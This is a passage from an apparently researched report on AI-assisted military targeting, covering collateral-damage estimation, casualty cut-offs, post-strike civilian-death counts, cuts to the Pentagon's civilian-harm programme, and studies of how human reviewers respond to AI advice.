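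Human staffs have always filtered options too. The "top ten" list in Anbar was a filter, and so is every short brief that a colonel prepares for a general. But software rules can be tested in a way that an officer's hunches can't, because the rules are written down. An inspector could run last month's targets through the formula with a different weight and count how often the top option changed.

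A preset in a shared targeting system can shape thousands of decisions because it applies to everyone who uses the system, while one officer's odd preference affects only the targets that officer handles. A badly chosen weight also skews every ranking in the same direction, so its errors don't cancel out as some of the mistakes of different officers do.

Correcting a faulty weight in the ranking software would improve every later ranking at once. But someone has to discover the problem first, which requires the old settings and a record of the options that did not reach the screen. The advantage therefore counts for little if the software saves only the final choice, or if its owners don't check the records.

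Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when software must show competing explanations, other targets or the uncertainty in its results, even if this takes longer. He accepts that missile defence may leave no time to show them. For a planned strike, which allows much more time, the extra row in the truck example would add very little delay.

### How planners estimate civilian harm

The expected deaths in such a table come from collateral damage estimation. Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) sets out US policy on both these estimates and no-strike lists. A version published by the US Department of Defense names five levels of analysis, which work roughly as follows:

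1. Initial analysis. Staff identify the target and look for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside the danger radius of the weapons they might use. If they find none, they can usually stop.
2. General analysis for precision-guided weapons. They check again using the danger radius for guided weapons as a group.
3. Weaponeering analysis. They compare particular weapons and may switch to a smaller bomb.
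4. Refined analysis. They consider details such as the strength of nearby buildings, the direction from which the bomb will arrive, and whether it will explode above or below ground.
5. Casualty analysis. If civilian buildings are still inside the radius, they estimate how many people the strike will kill or injure.

At the last level, staff use a table of population densities because they seldom know exactly who is in a building. In simplified form, the estimate is A × p × h, where A is the floor area the blast affects, p is the assumed number of people per unit of area, and h is the share of those people the blast is likely to harm.

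A hypothetical house has 200 square metres of floor. The table assumes three people per 100 square metres by day and six at night, and planners expect the strike to kill half of those inside, so they estimate three deaths by day and six at night. If twenty relatives have fled the fighting and moved in, the house holds 32 people at night and the likely toll is 16. The night estimate would then be ten deaths too low, even if the weapon data and the arithmetic were perfect.

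Staff must also decide who counts as a civilian. If the database lists a building as a barracks, they may count everyone inside as a fighter. At Minab, staff relying on the official record could have estimated that a school full of children had no civilians in it. Collateral damage estimation predicts harm around a target, so it offers little protection when the target has been misidentified.

The models also tend to leave out secondary explosions, such as fuel catching fire, and later effects, such as a hospital losing power. The method is still in use. An August 2026 course syllabus from the Joint Chiefs of Staff lists tables of danger radii and a casualty estimation worksheet alongside the software.

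### Casualty cut-offs

A casualty cut-off is the maximum number of expected civilian deaths that a commander may accept in a strike without a superior's approval (Dorsey, 2025, *Proportionality under Pressure*). The US military calls this the "non-combatant casualty cut-off value". The cut-off determines who must approve a strike. That officer must still judge whether the harm would be excessive, so the cut-off does not settle whether the strike is lawful.

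Suppose the cut-off for sending a strike to a higher commander is 10 expected civilian deaths. If a headquarters plans a hundred strikes that it expects to kill nine civilians each, the estimates add up to 900 deaths. None of those strikes would go to a higher commander, although a single strike with an estimate of 12 would.

A total of 900 expected deaths does not by itself show that any of the hundred strikes was unlawful, since the proportionality rule applies to each attack. But a senior commander might well want to know about it. A second limit, on the running total, would help. If the force had to consult the senior commander before the total passed 100, it would do so before the twelfth strike.

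A cut-off also gives planners a reason to prefer estimates below it. An estimate of 11 means calling headquarters and perhaps waiting a long time, while assuming that a few people are away at work might lower it to 9. Planners can do this without lying because the true number is uncertain. A force could check for this by counting how often each estimate occurs. If it found many nines and almost no tens or elevens, it should review how staff reached the nines.

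The cut-off for US forces in the 2003 invasion of Iraq was reportedly 30. American commanders later used lower cut-offs, sometimes zero. According to Defense Daily, Lloyd Austin, a general who later became defense secretary, was known for giving commanders flexibility when a cut-off would have prevented a strike.

Very low limits on civilian harm can hinder military operations. In 2015, planners of the air campaign against Islamic State in Syria told David Deptula, a retired US lieutenant general, that a target could take more than 45 days to approve. Deptula told Air & Space Forces Magazine that for some targets the planners had to be completely certain of causing no civilian harm. In that time the target might move or be used to kill people.

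The Pentagon removed the cut-off from its doctrine in 2018. Defense Daily reports that the Pentagon says its estimates are rigorous and that it routinely updates the method. Sarah Holewinski, the Washington director of Human Rights Watch and a former adviser to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, argued that without a cut-off or something like it, commanders have no "forcing mechanism" to make them discuss how many civilian deaths they will accept.

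Reports on Israel's war in Gaza describe much higher limits on civilian deaths than the Israeli military reportedly used before. Dorsey quotes an operator who told +972 Magazine that killing 20 civilians needed no special permission if the target had worn a Hamas uniform in the past year or two. Air & Space Forces Magazine, citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that the military raised its limit for each high-level Hamas operative from one civilian death to 15. The two figures may refer to different ranks of target or different dates, and neither comes from a published order.

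The Israeli military says that its targeting decisions comply with the law. JUSTICE, a legal journal, defends the military by adding that standing procedures require staff to minimise harm around each target. Both statements could be true of a strike expected to harm 20 civilians, but they don't give the military's limits on civilian harm or its reasons for choosing them.

### From body counts to cut-offs

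Dorsey sees cut-offs as part of a long shift towards using numbers in war. Histories of that shift usually start with Vietnam, where American commanders had no clear front line to measure progress by, so they counted enemy dead. Units under pressure to show results had a reason to inflate the counts, and could report dead villagers as fighters. A related programme, the Hamlet Evaluation System, scored villages on factors such as enemy presence and government control. Some of the reports behind these precise-looking scores were subjective or manipulated.

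Critics later coined the term "McNamara fallacy" for the habit of treating whatever one can't measure as unimportant. It is named after the defense secretary who received the Igloo White proposal.

Body counts were a measure of success, so the people who produced them had an incentive to report high numbers. A cut-off is meant to limit harm, but the people who produce the estimates also have an interest in the result, because low estimates are rewarded.

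Dorsey mainly objects that proportionality requires a judgement about a particular attack, and that a fixed number encourages commanders to skip that judgement. Part of the reason is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure one hears. If software estimates four deaths and a drone crew then reports a wedding next door, the commander may raise the estimate to six when it should be forty. She also fears that officers who routinely follow a system's recommendations will lose the ability to make the judgement themselves. She thinks AI increases both risks by producing more estimates more quickly.

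Woodcock makes a related argument about legal terms such as "excessive" and "feasible", which are deliberately open and get their meaning partly from what commanders regularly do. In the University of Amsterdam's *AI in warfare is reshaping international law* (2026), an interview about her thesis, she points out that a reasonable mistake about a target is often lawful. A commander can't foresee which answers from an opaque system will be wrong. If armed forces come to treat those errors as a normal feature of the technology, mistakes that once looked careless could start to look reasonable without any government deciding to change the law.

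Woodcock wants commanders to have "space to hesitate", meaning time to bring in experience, intuition and moral values, which speed can take away. The table of contents of her thesis suggests that how information is displayed matters too, as it lists sections on how systems frame information and on "seamless" decision spaces, where nothing prompts a person to stop.

Hesitation can also lead to deaths if the rockets in the truck are about to be fired. A commander without an estimate still has some idea of how many people may die, but nobody else can check it. This is why Holewinski and Dorsey can share a concern for civilians and still disagree about cut-offs. Holewinski thinks the number gets officers to discuss civilian deaths, while Dorsey worries that it lets them stop. Who is right probably depends on the force. Officers are likely to discuss civilian deaths if a limit of zero sends nearly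 every doubtful case to a general, but they could easily stop doing so if the limit is 20 and the campaign involves many strikes a day.

### The case for estimation

The military lawyers and veterans who defend these procedures have a good argument, because a planner who sees that a large bomb would damage a block of flats can choose a smaller bomb, another angle of attack or a later hour. Just Security's *Avoiding Collateral Damage on the Battlefield*, by contributors who have served in military operations, calls such processes important ways to limit harm but warns that many would be unworkable against an enemy of nearly equal strength.

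The accuracy of the estimates is less clear. Analysts cited by Defense Daily said that the US military had never calibrated the method against the results of real strikes. They argued that better calibration could correct estimates that are too low and remove false concerns that block a strike.

An uncalibrated method can still be useful for comparing weapons. Suppose every estimate is half the true figure, so a bomb estimated to kill three people would kill six, and one estimated to kill six would kill 12. The planner will still correctly choose the first bomb. But if only the second is available and the cut-off for higher approval is 10 deaths, the strike will go ahead without the approval it should have needed. Estimates therefore deserve more trust for choosing between weapons than for deciding who must approve a strike.

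### Software that searches for civilians

Software can also look for civilians a database has missed. Palantir's Collateral Concern Check searches an area around a proposed target for schools, hospitals, housing and similar places, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It always searches the global no-strike list. Users can add other sources, and they decide how far from the target to search and how many checks to run.

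The company's engineers say that much useful information never reaches a structured database. It may be in an aid group's PDF, a news photograph or a social media post, which staff rarely have time to search by hand. Another Palantir program, Target Workbench, can use AI to scan such material and suggest where civilians may be. A user confirms or rejects each suggestion, and later checks include the confirmed ones. Lauren Spink of the Center for Civilians in Conflict, which campaigns to reduce civilian deaths, thinks AI could help armed forces improve their record on civilian harm. She also suggests combining it with better data on local terrain and building materials to model how weapons would affect infrastructure.

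Reuters found the school at Minab in business listings. Software that searched those listings might have shown a warning beside the target, but a search limited to the no-strike list would probably have found nothing.

The user's settings are also a form of choice architecture. If the search radius is 200 metres, a clinic 220 metres away won't appear, even if the chosen bomb can damage it. A wider radius and more sources would find the clinic, but would also return more old addresses, closed schools and duplicates for someone to sort through. The display could state which sources the software searched, how far it looked and how old the data were, so that a commander would be less likely to assume that an empty result means there is nothing nearby.

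Deptula embraces such tools for campaigns like the one in Afghanistan, but doubts they would help in a war with China. He expects thousands or even tens of thousands of targets a day there, and thinks the most important ones, such as commanders in deep bunkers, would have few civilians nearby. A US defence official who spoke anonymously to the magazine disagreed, saying that speed greatly increases the risk to civilians and that jamming could send weapons off course. The official argued that even a small reduction in harm would be worth pursuing. Automated search has the clearest advantage over manual search when there are thousands of targets, provided someone still has time to read the results.

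## What is counted after a strike

An estimate of civilian harm can improve only if somebody compares it with the actual harm. A force could make that comparison during assessment, the last phase of the targeting cycle. Assessment covers damage to the target and the strike's effect on the enemy, and can also cover harm to civilians.

### The roof, the rockets and the people inside

Suppose a force bombs the warehouse by the port. Analysts can compare the next clear satellite image with earlier ones and see that the roof has collapsed. Damage to a building is usually the easiest result to measure, because it is outdoors and remains visible for weeks. The force also has a reason to check the damage, since it may need to strike again.

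Analysts must infer more to judge a strike's effect on the enemy. If rocket fire falls by a third the following week, the enemy may have run short of rockets or may be saving them for an attack. Analysts need to know how many rockets the enemy would have fired without the strike, which no sensor can record.

Harm to civilians is the hardest to measure from the air. A camera can't show who is under the rubble or whether an injured person dies in hospital a week later. Neighbours, doctors and relatives often know, but somebody has to ask them.

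*The Uncounted* (Khan and Gopal, 2017) describes how the US-led coalition against Islamic State looked for civilian deaths from its strikes in Iraq. Pilots and other staff evaluated each strike. If a civilian car had driven into view just before impact, or footage of the aftermath showed signs of civilians, officials reviewed the imagery and the crew's testimony. Most of the deaths the coalition acknowledged came from these reviews. When outsiders reported deaths, officials looked for a matching strike in their log and checked drone footage and other records. They rejected the vast majority of these reports. The coalition did not routinely send investigators to strike sites, citing access and security.

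The check after a strike therefore relied largely on the same kind of overhead video as the check before it. Rubble will probably hide a family that the roof hid from the drone, and analysts who took the men in a house for fighters will probably count them as dead fighters. Lieutenant General Jeffrey Harrigian, who commanded the American air forces in the region, told the reporters that "we see what we see from altitude". He thought finding the truth would take both that view and interviews on the ground.

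### Ninety-five minutes of video

In September 2015, coalition aircraft bombed two neighbouring houses in Mosul, killing Basim Razzo's wife, daughter, brother and nephew. Razzo survived with a shattered hip. Khan and Gopal later obtained part of the coalition's investigation.

Intelligence had described the houses as an Islamic State command centre, possibly because a source confused them with a nearby compound that the group had briefly occupied. A drone filmed the property for 95 minutes over three days. The video showed no weapons, but it showed men opening a gate to visitors, which the analysts thought consistent with a headquarters. It also showed no women or children outdoors. Women in Mosul rarely left the house under Islamic State, and most of the filming took place in the afternoon heat, so the video was unlikely to show the family even if they were at home.

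The coalition posted footage of the strike online, describing it as an attack on a car-bomb factory. About six weeks later, an internal review concluded that the strike had probably killed civilians. But the coalition left the deaths out of its public count for more than a year, which a spokesman called "an administrative oversight". When the reporters asked about the date on the video, a press officer replied that the log had no entries for that day. The investigators could not review the drone footage because an equipment error had destroyed it, but they still concluded that the targeting process "remains sound".

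Khan and Gopal told Airwars that this should have been a best case for the coalition. Staff had planned the strike in advance, and a supposed headquarters was among the targets that required the strongest evidence.

### A survey of 103 strikes

The reporters surveyed the town centres of Shura and Qaiyara and the Aden neighbourhood of Mosul, all formerly held by Islamic State, to find out how often such deaths went unrecorded. They visited the sites of all 103 air strikes they could identify there. They compared satellite images from before and after the strikes, and excluded damage from ground fighting and demolitions. They also interviewed hundreds of witnesses, searched the rubble for bomb fragments and signs of fighters, and checked each reported civilian death with local administrators, security forces or health officials.

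Iraq's own air force was bombing the same areas, so the reporters asked American analysts to compare the sites with the coalition's strike log.

| Sites included | Strikes | Strikes that killed civilians | Civilians killed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within 50 metres of a logged coalition strike | 30 | 6 | At least 21 |
| Within 600 metres | 65 | 15 | At least 54 |
| Whole sample | 103 | About 1 in 5 | 75 |

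Roughly one strike in five killed a civilian in each group of sites studied. The coalition's own count was 89 of its more than 14,000 strikes in Iraq, or one in 157.

The reporters' rate is 31 times the official one, but it covers three built-up areas, while the official rate covers all of Iraq, where some strikes presumably hit remote positions. The reporters' sample is also small, at thirty strikes. If it was random, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in ten to more than one in three, though even one in ten would be about 16 times the official rate. The coalition had acknowledged none of the 21 deaths at the sites closest to its own logged strikes, and that finding doesn't depend on a comparison with the rest of Iraq.

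Khan and Gopal think their sample probably understates the harm. It excludes western Mosul, where the fighting was worst, and strikes after December 2016, when more commanders gained the authority to call them in. Some residents may have hidden a dead relative's ties to Islamic State, which would make the sample overstate the harm, though the reporters also looked for physical evidence of fighters.

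About a third of the deadly strikes seem to have had an Islamic State target nearby, but in about half, the reporters could find none. In one case, an informant reported a mortar under some trees near Qaiyara's rail yard. The mortar was gone by the time the coalition acted, and the strike killed members of a family who lived there.

The strike log had gaps too, although an Air Force captain said the military had "100 percent accountability" for where it had used its weapons. The log put the nearest strike 600 metres from Qaiyara's water plant, but the coalition's video showed a direct hit on the plant. A spokesman said a similar mismatch at a bridge arose because the coalition had carried out several strikes within an hour and logged only one. An official who checks a reported death against such a log may therefore say, honestly but wrongly, that no strike took place there.

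### How missing deaths distort the next estimate

Calibrating casualty estimates against past strikes helps only if the force has looked properly for the dead. Suppose staff predict that 100 strikes will kill 50 civilians. The strikes kill 200, but the force records only 20 of the deaths. Staff who compare the prediction with the record will conclude that their method overestimated the deaths by a factor of two and a half, when it underestimated them by a factor of four. If they correct the method to match the record, they will predict 20 deaths from the next 100 similar strikes, a tenth of the likely number.

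Staff can also draw the wrong lesson from the recorded deaths. The coalition generally explained the deaths it acknowledged as unavoidable accidents, such as a car driving into the target area after the crew had released the bomb. A camera aimed at the target is more likely to record that car than a family asleep indoors. Staff who study the recorded cases might therefore learn to watch the road more carefully but learn little about why they chose the wrong house.

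Lindsay found a similar lack of feedback in Anbar, where the mission spreadsheet did not even name the target. In 2021 the Pentagon's inspector general found that Central Command generally followed its procedures before strikes but could not draw appropriate lessons afterwards because casualty records were poor (cited in DoD Inspector General, 2026).

Khan's 2021 study for The New York Times drew on the Pentagon's confidential casualty assessments, such as the one on the Ramadi strike. She traced deaths to mistaken identity, confirmation bias and footage that did not show civilians who were there. The assessments are good evidence of how errors happened but weaker evidence of how often they happened, because they cover only cases that somebody reported to the military.

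### When outsiders' counts reach the military

During the Iraq campaign, the coalition's former commander, Lieutenant General Stephen Townsend, complained that critics often relied on scant information from questionable sources. Outside groups can make mistakes, but according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), the Pentagon accepted that American strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed 80 civilians at a port and 68 at a detention centre. It also accepted five deaths in a third case, in Sanaa.

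Airwars had referred all three cases to the military. It counted at least 84 deaths at the port, slightly more than the official figure, and initially three or four in Sanaa, slightly fewer than the official figure. The totals for the whole campaign differ much more, with 153 deaths in the official report and at least 224 in Airwars' records. Most of that difference probably comes from incidents that the Pentagon did not accept at all.

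### Somalia before and after Maven

In December 2017, the US military introduced Maven's object-detection software at a base in Somalia. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) uses Airwars' records to compare the two years before with the two years after. The counts below come from a summary of that analysis, Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike are calculated from those counts.

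| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths came from the greater number of strikes. If deaths per strike had stayed the same, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 people, so the higher rate accounts for about 19 of the 79 deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, but one in seven of the 64 strikes is only about nine strikes, so the difference could plausibly be due to chance.

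The rules had also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". His administration loosened the requirement for near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians, and it let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could have increased both the number of strikes and the harm from each one.

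It is also unclear how much the troops used Maven after some disconnected the early version, so its arrival doesn't mean it contributed to any particular strike. The Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI.

The comparison therefore can't show that Maven caused the extra deaths. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed, and argues instead that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. That conclusion is fair for Somalia, but the same gaps in the records would also have hidden a modest benefit, for example if Maven had prevented some deaths while looser rules caused more. A better test would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, in the same months and under the same rules.

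Such a comparison is becoming harder because US Africa Command stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. By 1 December 2026, it had announced at least 104 strikes in Somalia that year (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*). The command has acknowledged only six civilian deaths over its years of operations there. Airwars estimates up to 170 in 103 incidents, according to a Guardian investigation reported by Al Jazeera.

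### A missing field

On the night of 2 February 2024, after a drone attack on an American base in Jordan, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven had helped identify the targets. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) traces one of the deaths. Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, was standing a few metres from a parked car in Iraq when a strike hit it. The US military accepted that it had killed him unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence.

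Airwars and The Independent asked whether AI had caused the error. A Central Command spokesperson replied that a comprehensive investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson added that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of those Moore had described.

The two answers are compatible if the file didn't mention software. When a strike record has no field for AI, an investigator will find no sign of AI in it, whether or not staff used any. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of American casualty assessments and says none has examined the technology used to choose the target.

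Some of the information may exist elsewhere. In 2025 the head of the agency that ran Maven said the agency had created a standard notice for AI-generated intelligence products. But the notice is of little use to a casualty investigator unless staff copy it into the strike record.

To learn from a mistake, an investigator would need to know what the software did, such as detecting a car or recommending a target, and whether a person checked the result. A box marked "AI used" wouldn't give enough detail, and Maven is now so widely used that staff might soon tick the box for almost every strike.

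### The civilian-harm programme

In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan to collect and use this kind of knowledge. According to ProPublica, the plan followed the Kabul drone strike and The New York Times' investigation. The programme, Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response, placed specialists in regional commands to study civilian life around possible targets. Some acted as a "red team", a group that looks for reasons a proposed strike might be wrong. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence trained staff and gathered lessons from past cases. The Army also began building a shared database to hold reports of civilian harm in a standard format.

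The Inspector General found that the programme was slow to hire staff, and that the committee in charge did not settle which offices were responsible for each task until December 2024. Testers found the database unusable, but the Army still expected to introduce it in October 2025. The Pentagon had also rejected a recommendation from congressional auditors to set measures of the programme's effect, so its supporters have no good figures on how many deaths it prevented.

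Former staff told ProPublica that the Pentagon had cut the programme by about 90 per cent by the time of the Minab strike. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that the programme's staff fell from just under 200 people to around two dozen, some of them part-time. The Center shrank from 40 people to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026). The Army stopped funding the database and the red-team instructors.

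The cuts removed both the planned common record and people who knew how to handle reports of harm. After the American attack on Venezuela in January 2026, Airwars tried to send evidence of civilian casualties to the responsible command, which had no procedure for receiving it. The Pentagon told Airwars to send it to the shrunken Center instead.

In May 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the war with Iran, said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools, according to The Intercept (2026). He knew of one active civilian-casualty investigation after US forces had used 13,629 munitions. The number of investigations is a poor measure of how many civilians died. A working database would have given staff one place to compare outside reports with the record of strikes, though it would not have established what happened at an Iranian hospital.

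The remaining staff have turned to AI for some of the work. The Center developed an assistant that summarises data about the civilian environment, and in one Army exercise it reportedly cut the time needed for an assessment by 97 per cent. The tool could help a small team a great deal, but the figure does not show whether the assessments were right. The assistant also relies on data that somebody has already collected.

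### The reasons for the cuts

Current and former officials told ProPublica that Hegseth considered the programme "woke" and at odds with "maximum lethality". He later told senior officers that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement". The Army's acting secretary called the programme redundant in a February 2025 memo and recommended that Congress repeal the law behind it.

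Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, argued in a written reply to the Inspector General that the Pentagon still complied with the law because it had appointed a senior official for civilian casualties and the Center still had full-time staff. He also wanted the Center and the policy to reflect the current leadership's priorities. The Inspector General was not satisfied, since the law also requires that official to oversee uniform standards for recording and investigating harm.

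The claim that the programme was redundant has some basis, because targeting staff already had to estimate civilian harm before it existed. But no other office was building a common record of what strikes had done to civilians, and Cooper's testimony suggests that nothing has replaced it.

Many senior officers also disagreed that protecting civilians made their forces less lethal. In early 2025, Hegseth asked commanders to choose between cutting 65 per cent of the staff, keeping only a small office in Washington, and ending the programme. Nine chose the 65 per cent cut, the mildest option, and two asked to keep everything. Central Command warned that losing its team would mean "an increased risk of target misidentification". Such errors also make strikes less effective, because the intended target is left standing.

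Former staff told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a larger team would have prevented deaths in Yemen or Iran. They were more confident that it would have led to immediate inquiries and more openness about civilian deaths.

In April 2026 Colby proposed restoring 70 full-time posts, about 35 per cent of the programme, and the commanders endorsed the idea. In his memo, he said these staff would cover investigations, reports to Congress and payments to people harmed by strikes. As of August, Hegseth had not announced a decision.

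## What a human reviewer can check

With fewer specialists looking for civilian harm, more depends on the officer who reviews a target before the strike. That officer may be unable to tell that the target is wrong, yet the Pentagon and the Israeli military both answer worries about AI by saying that a person makes the final decision.

### Approving, understanding and finding an error

In the earlier invented example, the record calls a warehouse a munitions store, although an aid agency now rents half of it. An officer can approve the target after confirming that the record is complete and that the no-strike list shows nothing nearby. A more careful officer may also understand that the recommendation is based on three pictures of trucks and an ambiguous phone call. But to find the error, somebody needs a fact that isn't in the record, such as a recent picture of the agency's vehicles or a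 conversation with someone who knows the port. Understanding the evidence makes this easier because the officer knows what to look at again.

Debates about military AI usually classify oversight by when the person can step in. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, sets out the usual terms. A person "in the loop" has to authorise each use of force. A person "on the loop" supervises a system that can attack by itself, and may have only a short time to veto an attack. "Off the loop" means the system finds and attacks targets with no human involvement. These terms leave out what the person knows. Bode also warns that a human in the loop may give a reassuring appearance of control without affecting the decision.

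The Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission in the US House of Representatives held a hearing called *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* on 16 September 2026. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control" (Oliverio, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, 2026). She said the person making the final decision often lacks the information, time or ability to challenge the system. Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA added that faster targeting makes it hard to establish whether anyone really exercised judgement before a strike.

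### When a second check adds nothing

The argument that approval on a screen may add little has three steps:

1. A check adds safety only if it uses other information than the recommendation did.
2. A targeting platform supplies both the recommendation and the evidence for it.
3. A person who approves a target using only the platform may therefore add little safety.

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20 per cent of wrong records. If their mistakes are independent, 4 of every 100 wrong records will get past both, and a third reviewer with separate information would cut that to fewer than one. If the reviewers all rely on the same outdated information and miss the same errors, 20 will get through however many reviewers there are.

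In most real cases, two reviewers' mistakes are probably partly correlated. If each reviewer misses a share m of the errors, and the correlation between their misses is c, from 0 to 1, the share that both miss is m² + c × m(1 − m). When m is 20 per cent and c is 0.5, both miss 12 per cent of the errors. The file will contain two signatures whatever the value of c, just as the reviewers before the Belgrade bombing had two matching sets of coordinates.

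A reviewer can catch some errors without new information, such as a mistyped coordinate or a conclusion that doesn't follow from the evidence. A sceptic watching the same video of Zemari Ahmadi's car in Kabul might have seen an aid worker making his rounds. But a reviewer who has only the same record can't catch the error when the evidence itself is wrong and nothing in it looks odd.

A platform can also hold information that the recommendation didn't use. Maven displays satellite images and reports as well as labels, so a reviewer who opens last week's image gets new information without leaving the program. The argument applies much less to a reviewer who has time to open the images and usually does than to one who just reads the summary and clicks.

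Three members of Congress have tried to write something like this argument into law. Their bill, introduced on 17 July 2026, would require human oversight of any intentionally lethal use of an AI-enabled weapon system, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act of 2026* (2026), would also require commanders or operators, for five years, to verify targets using a second source "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence". Missile defences are exempt.

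When only software has detected a vehicle, this rule would make somebody check another source. It would have helped much less at Minab, because people had written the wrong entry in the official database. A reviewer could apparently have satisfied the rule by comparing Maven's recommendation with that entry, even though the recommendation relied on it. The bill distinguishes human sources from AI sources, but whether two sources share an origin matters more. The bill also sets no limit on how old the second source may be.

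### A thousand targets in a day

A separate source is useful only if someone has time to read it. The table shows how much work it would take to review each target once at the average pace of the war with Iran, at its first-day pace, and at the Army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour. The staffing figures are based on 12-hour shifts without breaks.

| Pace | Ten minutes each | One hour each |
|---|---|---|
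| 340 a day | 57 person-hours (5 people) | 340 person-hours (29 people) |
| 1,000 a day | 167 person-hours (14 people) | 1,000 person-hours (84 people) |
| 1,000 an hour, all day | 4,000 person-hours (334 people) | 24,000 person-hours (2,000 people) |

If staff made 1,000 decisions an hour and each took an hour to review, the work would require 1,000 reviewers, about as many people as the 2003 targeting cell whose work Maven supposedly lets 20 people do. The real number would be lower because staff could dismiss many candidates in seconds, but 20 people can't make 1,000 decisions an hour and also look carefully at each target.

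The workloads in the other rows are far more manageable. Twenty-nine qualified reviewers is not a large number for a headquarters running a war. The first day's targets were also mostly fixed sites, which staff can review in advance. Six or seven people working ordinary weeks for a month could spend an hour on each of 1,000 sites. Planners added some sites in the last weeks, and these would have needed a quicker review, but a headquarters that lacks this many reviewers has made a choice about staffing.

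Whether the extra hours would find mistakes depends on the data. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 records are wrong. If evidence that contradicts a record is within a reviewer's reach, a ten-minute review finds it 40 per cent of the time and an hour's review 90 per cent. With these invented figures, the reviewers would catch the following numbers of wrong records:

| | Ten minutes each | One hour each |
|---|---|---|
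| Contradicting evidence within reach for 10 of the 100 | 4 | 9 |
| Contradicting evidence within reach for 80 of the 100 | 32 | 72 |

Adding staff moves the force from the left column to the right, and improving the data moves it from the upper row to the lower. In this example, giving reviewers access to the evidence helps more than giving them six times as much time, though the best result requires both. At Minab, a reviewer with an extra hour would not have found the analyst's remark by searching the official database, but probably would have seen the school by studying a recent satellite image.

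Shereshevsky (2026) argues in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that software that produces targets much faster could allow far greater destruction, even if reviewers make no mistakes and every strike is lawful. The law permits attacks on lawful targets but doesn't require them, and armed forces have left many alone, partly because they lacked the capacity to attack them all. A reviewer who sees one target at a time would struggle to notice the rise in total destruction. Shereshevsky presents this as a theory and leaves open whether armies in a bitter urban war would show more restraint without the software.

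### Do people accept what the machine suggests?

GZERO Media relays Katrina Manson's account of an army artillery targeter who distrusted the software at first but came to trust it. He eventually found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little indication of why the software had flagged them. His experience is consistent with automation bias, but we can't tell from one soldier's story how common this is, and the software may have been right each time he clicked. Experiments can compare people's choices with the correct answer.

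Researchers also study the opposite of automation bias, algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even when they have good reason to rely on it. Horowitz and Kahn tested for both among 9,000 adults in nine countries in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024). Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then received a suggestion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the suggestion was right and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in training.

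People who knew least about AI had a 20 per cent chance of switching their answer after AI advice, compared with 25 per cent for people with some background in AI and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while people who know more understand its limits. But these percentages measure willingness to switch, and switching is the right choice when the advice is good.

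In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's answer.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
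| Switched to a wrong AI answer, as a share of all rounds analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Estimated chance of doing so when the AI was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Did not switch after correct AI advice, as a share of all rounds analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The second row is the most useful because it excludes rounds where the advice was right and allows for the cadets' greater skill at the task. By that measure, the cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often. They also switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was supposedly well tested, but whether the adviser was a person or an AI made little difference.

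The last row, which Kahn and colleagues call algorithm aversion, probably exaggerates people's distrust because it counts anyone who kept their first answer as rejecting the advice. They analysed 516 rounds for the cadets, about as many as would have included any AI advice, so the last row seems to include people who kept their answer because the AI agreed with it. They acknowledge that they can't separate distrust from confidence in one's first answer.

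The cadets' better result may come from their training, but the study can't prove it, because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after AI had become much more familiar. Classifying aircraft for a little extra course credit is also very different from choosing targets in a war.

Soldiers who already work in targeting would be better subjects. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an Israeli study, reports the largest military experiment. Personnel using a replica targeting system tended to distrust the AI's advice. According to Shereshevsky, who helped run the study, participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than from software. The difference disappeared when the information was more detailed. He stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

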